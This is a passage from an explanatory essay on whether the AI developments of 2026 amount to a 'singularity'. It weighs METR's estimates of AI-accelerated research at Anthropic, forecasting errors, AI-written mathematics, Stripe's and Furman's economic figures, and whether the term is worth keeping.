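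If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did this part instantly but gave no help with the other 74%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast as it would without AI. METR estimates a 1.9-fold pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, which implies a factor of about 1.7. The comparison is rough, partly because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from assisting people with work that they lead. METR's investigation found the same pattern, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026).

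METR warned that its figure of 1.9 might be too high. The index behind it covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI is strongest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows that AI does best at research when people have already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Shivam reports that Claude agents given an AI safety problem of this kind closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, summarizes METR's similar view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though the pace could increase further.

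This could change soon. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger role, and The Indian Express reports that METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Zvi Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he cautions that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. The extrapolation uses about a year of faster progress at one company, so it can't show whether the returns to research will stay high enough as AI takes over the rest of the work.

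In November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in his company's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, whereas Anthropic had reserved the term for AI that builds them alone, so his claim doesn't contradict Anthropic's "not there yet". By Kavukcuoglu's looser definition, self-improvement began long before 2026, and what has changed is how much of the work AI does.

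#### Failed prediction

Many forecasters have misjudged AI's progress. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by about 2050, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, within about three years. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% in 2026. Stripe told its investors that wise people's predictions had already proved badly wrong, and gave the growing difficulty of prediction as one reason to stay private.

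These errors don't show that prediction has failed in Vinge's sense. Greenblatt and the survey respondents both underestimated progress, and forecasters who consistently guess too late can improve by guessing earlier dates. If forecasts had become worthless, errors would be equally likely in either direction. Vinge's claim also concerns the time after superhuman minds replace people as the source of progress. People still choose most of the research directions, so evidence from 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

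#### Acceleration

The "extraordinary acceleration of change" that Kahn (2026) describes in *Welcome to the singularity* is at least partly in dispute. Kahn writes that it is not up for debate, but Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in its own AI research. Even the doubling at Anthropic wouldn't meet Kurzweil's definition, which requires change too fast for people without machine enhancement to follow.

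Mathematics comes closest to meeting one of these definitions. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers that an unreleased model wrote on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect to need months or years to work through and understand the proofs.

A single batch doesn't show that mathematicians have permanently fallen behind, because even if they need a year to digest it, they will catch up if nothing else arrives. But if a similar batch arrives every month, they will fall another eleven months behind each month, and Kurzweil's description would fit mathematics quite well. For this to be the singularity he predicted, the description would also have to fit most of technology and daily life.

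#### Economic growth

Stripe's evidence is real but narrow. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through one of Stripe's products more than doubled, and that Stripe's typical new customer in 2026 earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Across the American economy, the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025, while larger firms have formed at roughly the same rate. Stripe acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, so its customers don't represent the whole economy. The number of new firms also doesn't show how much they produce.

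So far, however, the AI boom has added little to total output. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. At the usual growth rate of a little over 2% a year, the economy grows by 0.3% in about seven weeks. The gain from data centers also comes from building infrastructure for AI, whereas an economic singularity requires AI to make the economy itself more productive. Furman called the signs of that "debatable and not large".

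In its letter, Stripe asks investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. Reaching that size would take 78 years at 3% growth a year and less than nine at 30%, which would clearly be explosive. The 2026 figures show nothing like 30% growth, but they don't rule it out for the 2030s, because many tasks still depend on people, and growth could rise sharply once machines can do those too.

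#### Superiority in all capabilities

The best models of 2026 are far better than almost everyone at mathematics, but they can't reliably load a dishwasher. Even in freelance computer work, they match professionals on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. So they don't dominate people on any list of tasks that includes ordinary physical ones. If the list leaves those out, the singularity is closer, but models would still have to catch up with people at choosing research problems and learning on the job. Musk's announcement in November is plausible only if mathematics counts for far more than everything else.

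### Should people keep the word?

Sandberg reports that some critics would drop the term "singularity", and the announcements of 2026 strengthen their case. The word lets a speaker make a dramatic claim and then defend a modest one. "We are in the singularity" sounds like an intelligence explosion, but if a critic points out that no explosion has happened, the speaker may reply that the singularity is gentle and happens bit by bit. Two people can also agree that it has begun while one means new companies and the other means mathematical proofs.

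Narrower terms than "singularity" are already spreading. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used "intelligence explosion" in the headline of a May article about Anthropic and recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how "recursive self-improvement" became popular on social media after Anthropic published its figures on Claude's code. Shivam prefers that term because people can check whether a system has crossed the threshold of building its own successor.

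The narrower terms have also become vague in practice. For example, Kavukcuoglu and Anthropic disagree about how much human help the AI may receive. Once both say how much they allow, they can look at the same facts. This makes their disagreement much easier to resolve than the one between Musk and Stripe, which no single question of this kind would settle.

The best reason to keep the term "singularity" is that the narrower terms leave out some of the ideas behind it. "Intelligence explosion" doesn't cover Vinge's claim that ordinary people couldn't understand what follows, or Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with machines. Anyone discussing these possibilities together needs a name for them, and readers will keep seeing "singularity" in books and speeches.

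The word therefore works well for a family of ideas but badly for an event that has or hasn't happened. Stripe's letter could have said only that people were founding companies much faster than before, losing little. Clark could have told the bankers that AI was solving problems scientists had failed to solve for decades, and that he expected all of science to speed up as a result. Both statements are clear enough to check in a few years.
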